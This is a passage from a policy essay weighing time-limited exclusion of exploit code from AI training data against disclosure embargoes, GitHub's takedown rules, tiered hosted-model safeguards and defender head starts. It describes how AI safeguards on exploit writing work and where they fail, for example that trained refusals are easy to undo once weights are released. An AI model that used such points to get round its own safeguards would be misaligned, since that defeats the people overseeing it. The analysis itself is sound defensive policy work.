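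The result is too uncertain to count as an argument for exclusion. The difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.075), and that p-value is probably too low because the test treats 144 combinations of model, question and prompt style as independent, although all of them used the same 384 vulnerabilities. The reference answers also contained errors. In one case, CISA's data listed no sign of exploitation for a flaw that had a proof of concept in a public archive. The two groups may also have had different mixes of correct answers, which can change an F1 score even if a model's judgement is equally good on both.

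The study also provides little evidence about exploit code, since only eight of the 384 vulnerabilities had an entry in the exploit archive that supplied material for the prompts. If stale reports are the problem, the rule would not solve it, because it leaves early advisories in the training data. At most, the study suggests that a model can judge how urgent a vulnerability is without having seen it in training.

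### Security knowledge without recent exploits

*MiST*'s 8-billion-parameter model made the security-test gains described earlier through extra training on material that the rule would mostly allow: vulnerability records, standard catalogues of weaknesses and attack methods, detection rules, threat reports and official guidance. A 32-billion-parameter version improved by about 8 points on the same tests.

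The biggest gains were in questions about threats and in applied analysis of reports. Recognising vulnerable code remained difficult. The small model correctly judged both the vulnerable and the repaired version of a function 14% of the time, up from 2%.

*MiST* suggests that training on records and guidance can get a developer much of the way to a model that understands vulnerabilities, explains them and suggests remedies. It doesn't show that exploit code is useless to defenders, because it did not include a model trained on a large collection of exploits for comparison. It also did not test its models on live work such as reading system logs or responding to an intrusion.

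Defenders who cannot use an outside service are the most likely to notice the exclusion. *MiST* points out that organisations with sensitive data typically have to run models on their own machines, and Chen and colleagues make a similar point about networks with no internet connection. These organisations often need small models, which are less able to work out an exploit from a patch, and their models may have no web search. The weak attackers described above have the same limitations but can overcome them more easily. Defenders may well outnumber attackers among people who use small models offline for security work.

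Attackers and defenders can both look up the exploit code. Advisories and patches stay in the training data, so the model can still explain what kind of flaw is involved if these were public by its cutoff. For newer flaws, a security team has to supply the advisory anyway. A team on a closed network, which already has to bring in software updates from outside, could bring in a collection of exploits the same way and let the model search it.

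This works only if someone maintains the collection and removes fake exploits. A large bank can do that more easily than a small hospital. But the hospital would face much the same task without any exclusion, because its model's training data would still lack exploits published after the data freeze. For both, a current collection is more useful than what the model learned in training.

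## Would a time limit work better outside pretraining?

Security researchers already withhold details of new flaws for limited periods, and code hosts and AI companies restrict exploit code in other ways. A time limit might work better as part of one of these practices than in pretraining.

### Existing time limits

Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a fix comes out in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline. A vendor that promises a fix within the next 14 days can get an extension, but the details still come out by day 120. The team reports that it disclosed 95 of 2,131 flaws before users had a patch (Google Project Zero, 2019, policy page last updated July 2025).

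Since July 2025 the team has also announced each report within about a week of making it. Willis (2025) explains that companies often take a long time to build a supplier's fix into their own products, and that early notice should help them prepare. The announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but includes no technical details or proof of concept.

Other groups use different starting points and limits:

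| Rule | Clock starts | Limit | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, no fix yet | Report to the vendor | 90 days | Technical details and proof of concept |
| Project Zero, fixed in time | Release of the fix | 30 days | Technical details and proof of concept |
| Linux distribution lists | Message to the private list | 14 days, preferably under 7 | The flaw itself |
| Same lists, separate exploit | Public description of the flaw | 1 to 30 days suggested | Exploit code |
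| Linux kernel security team | A finished fix | 7 days, exceptionally 14 | The fix |
| Google's kernelCTF | Public disclosure of the flaw | 30 days suggested | Exploit code |

Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* gives the rules for the distribution lists, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* gives those for the kernel team. Google uses kernelCTF rewards to encourage the delay. Researchers must publish their exploit to get the reward, but Google doesn't process the reward until 30 days after the flaw became public. Researchers who wait longer to publish are paid later.

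None of these limits depends on how many users have installed the fix. Based on the Qualys data, a 30-day delay corresponds very roughly to an exclusion threshold of one third, well above the earlier examples of 10% and 20%.

The Linux distribution lists suggest basing the delay for an exploit on how long other people would need to write one. Before September 2023, reporters had to post such exploits within 7 days of the public description. Solar Designer (2023) announced in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* that the rule had been relaxed. If a model can rebuild an exploit from a patch in an hour, a delay based on writing time should shrink to almost nothing, even if owners take months to patch, whereas the exclusion rule would keep the code out for those months.

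Evidence of attacks shortens Project Zero's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 7, but it would start or extend a training exclusion if it led to a CISA listing. Both make sense because secrecy keeps information from owners who need it to protect themselves, while an exclusion keeps it only from a model.

### Shorter embargoes in 2026

An embargo works only if nobody else finds the flaw while it lasts. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%.

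In May 2026 Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, proposed a rule that anyone who finds a bug with AI must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find the same bugs, often on the same day. greg k-h (2026), another kernel developer, approved the wording. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware.

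The current Linux kernel documentation tells people who report bugs not to publish a *reproducer*, code that triggers the bug, and to offer it to maintainers on request. Like the exclusion rule, this lets people discuss the flaw while the code stays out of circulation, but the Linux policy has no end date.

Dahlman argued on the oss-security list that if a small model on a home computer can find a flaw, other people will probably find it too. That is less likely if the search took tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The kernel rule treats both cases the same way.

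GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported on or after 1 August. The number of AI-generated reports prompted the change, but the maintainer who announced it thought the shorter deadline would probably work better anyway. GNOME's developers usually fix a flaw within one to three weeks or never, so the longer deadline mostly delayed help from outsiders. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* still showed 90-day deadlines in November 2026.

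CERT.at's *On the cyber-security implications of current LLMs* (2026), from Austria's computer emergency team, describes the period of secrecy as collapsing. Embargoes on the Linux distribution lists have not collapsed so far. Openwall (2026) gives a median embargo of 6.7 days for 139 reports from January to October. September and October had the lowest monthly medians, 2.1 and 5.0 days, but September had only nine reports. These figures leave out flaws that their finders published immediately without using the private lists.

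Individual embargoes can fail quickly. On 7 May, a planned five-day embargo on a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag ended after four hours. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes what appears to be the same case. Hyunwoo Kim had posted a fix publicly but shared its security implications only with a closed list. Someone else noticed the change, worked out the implications and published them.

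### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

The closest precedent for withholding exploit code because systems remain unpatched comes from GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft released patches for four zero-days in Exchange, its email server software, and announced that a Chinese hacking group was exploiting them. Other groups soon began exploiting the flaws too, which became known as ProxyLogon. Hackers broke into at least 30,000 servers in the United States, according to reports cited by Vice.

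On 10 March the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. Jang had worked it out from the patches. *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (The Record, 2021) reports that GitHub removed the code six hours later. GitHub said it did so because the code targeted "a recently disclosed vulnerability that is being actively exploited".

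Many researchers objected to the removal. Some accused GitHub of a double standard, because a patch was already available and GitHub had allowed exploits for other companies' patched software. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argued that a working exploit can push organisations to patch. Tenable complained in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal stopped defenders from analysing the code while attacks continued.

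Others defended GitHub. Some analysts told CyberScoop that small organisations lack the resources to patch quickly. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary thought researchers should publish defensive advice based on an exploit and keep the code to themselves. Malwarebytes (2021) had some sympathy with the removal because tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched, but expected the code to resurface elsewhere. Jang told Vice that taking the code down was "ok", and that the aim of publishing it was to warn people to patch.

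Nobody seems to have measured whether the removal prevented any attacks. It probably had little effect, because copies were already available on another site. The code did not work as posted, although three researchers told The Record that it worked after some adjustments. GitHub later let Jang and others upload it again.

In April 2021, GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) proposed new rules that would have let GitHub remove legitimate research code if attackers were using it. About a month later, GitHub announced its revised policy in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). It now explicitly allows exploit code for research and assumes that people who post it mean well.

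GitHub may still restrict a particular copy in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when an ongoing attack uses GitHub to deliver the code. It usually requires users to log in to see the copy, and removes it only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary "where feasible", and the owner can appeal.

The policy does not mention patch status. It also no longer seems to cover a case like Jang's, because attackers were exploiting Exchange but were not known to be using GitHub to deliver Jang's code. GitHub removed the code in 2021 for a reason close to the one behind the exclusion rule, but after a month of public comment it adopted a much narrower policy.

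A login requirement would probably keep exploit code away from ordinary web crawlers while letting researchers read it. If GitHub applied it to new exploits for a few months, many AI developers would leave the code out of their training data without having to build a filter. But every reader would need an account, and anyone could copy the code to a site without the restriction.

### Rules for hosted models

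The developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards at any time without retraining it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May 2026:

| Access | Who gets it | Response in OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Refuses to write an exploit for a published CVE, and offers a version scanner or detection rules |
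| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but won't run it against a live target |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group with stronger verification | Runs the exploit against a live target for authorised testing |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals can get trusted access by verifying their identity online, and companies can apply through an OpenAI representative. OpenAI says that even verified defenders cannot use the model to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. Its post gives example responses but no figures on how many attacks the safeguards prevent or how many legitimate users they turn away.

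In these examples, the model's response depends on who is asking and what they plan to do with the exploit, not on patch status. The CVE in the first two examples is a critical flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, and became public on 3 December 2025. When OpenAI published the examples 155 days later, the default model still refused. A restriction with a 20% threshold would already have ended, based on the 97-day window from the latest Qualys data, while one with a 10% threshold would have had almost four months left.

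No AI developer appears to have published a safeguard that depends on patch status. A simple version would be:

> Refuse to write an exploit for vulnerability v for an unverified user while S_v(today) > θ.

A time limit on a hosted model would avoid the main timing problem with pretraining. With a 270-day window, it could protect the owners of vulnerable systems for all 270 days, whereas the training filter for GPT-6 Astra could protect them for at most 144 days after the model's release. It would also cover flaws disclosed after the training data freeze, which make up most of those still exposed. If a patch failed, the developer could reinstate the restriction the same day.

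Identity checks would still be necessary, because defenders need exploits most while many systems are unpatched. Patch status could determine when everyone else gets access, which would help small organisations that never apply for verification. The maximum share of systems still unpatched should probably be lower than the one for training data, because a model that writes a working exploit on request helps an attacker more than one that merely has old exploit code among its training documents.

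Like the training filter, the rule would lack data on unpatched systems, so the practical substitute would again be a fixed delay for each type of product. The developer would also have to work out which flaw a request concerns, even when the user doesn't give a CVE number.

The developer could apply a similar rule to a model's web search, leaving out of the results any pages with exploit code for flaws above the threshold until the exclusion ends. People could still find the code through ordinary search engines, so the rule would mainly affect those who rely on a model to find and explain it.

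### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also release a powerful model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that after six weeks, researchers and partners had found more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects.

That figure counts flaws found, and analysis of them was still under way. A head start protects users only if developers fix the flaws and owners install the patches before attackers get a similar model. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers fix few of the flaws reported to them in bulk, so many will probably still be open by then.

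The head start also had no fixed length. It lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3's weights became available. Z.ai delayed releasing those weights by only two weeks.

### Comparing the places for a time limit

| Place | How quickly it can follow patch status | After someone downloads the weights | Cost to defenders | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | At the next data collection, often months away | Still works, unless someone trains the code back in | Nobody can get the code from the model's memory, including verified defenders | Model developer |
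| Later training | At the next update, after weeks or months | Missing code stays missing, but trained refusals are easier to undo | Missing code affects everyone until the next update | Model developer |
| Hosted safeguards | The same day | Stop working | Refusals for people without verified access | Model developer |
| Search tools | Within a day or so | Users can choose another search tool | Defenders have to find the code elsewhere | Model developer or search company |
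| Code hosting | Within hours | No effect on code the model has already learned | Defenders lose easy access, even if they don't use AI | Hosting company, with appeals at GitHub |

For hosted models, a time limit works better in safeguards than in pretraining. Developers can keep safeguards closely matched to patch status and make exceptions for defenders. A pretraining filter adds little for these models, except as a backup when a safeguard fails.

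Filtering pretraining data has an effect even when the developer doesn't control the running model. Leaving code out of later training does too, but it can't remove what a model learned in pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering also withstood far more fine-tuning than safeguards added afterwards. Training data are therefore the most durable place for a restriction on an open-weight model, especially a small one that people run without web search.

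That advantage lasts only while open-weight models can't build exploits without the published code. CERT.at predicted in June 2026 that open-weight models would match Mythos Preview within a few months, and GLM-5.3 soon matched it at building exploits. Attackers can also choose whichever open-weight model is most useful, so the exclusion would work only if nearly every developer releasing a capable one adopted it.

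The developer of an open-weight model could also delay its release. If Apertus 1.5 had come out 20 days later, every 97-day exclusion starting at its data freeze would have ended before release. With a 20% threshold, that delay would have replaced the filter, and the developer could have kept all the code in the training data. With a 10% threshold, the extra wait would have been 193 days, which is longer than Mythos Preview's head start over GLM-5.3.
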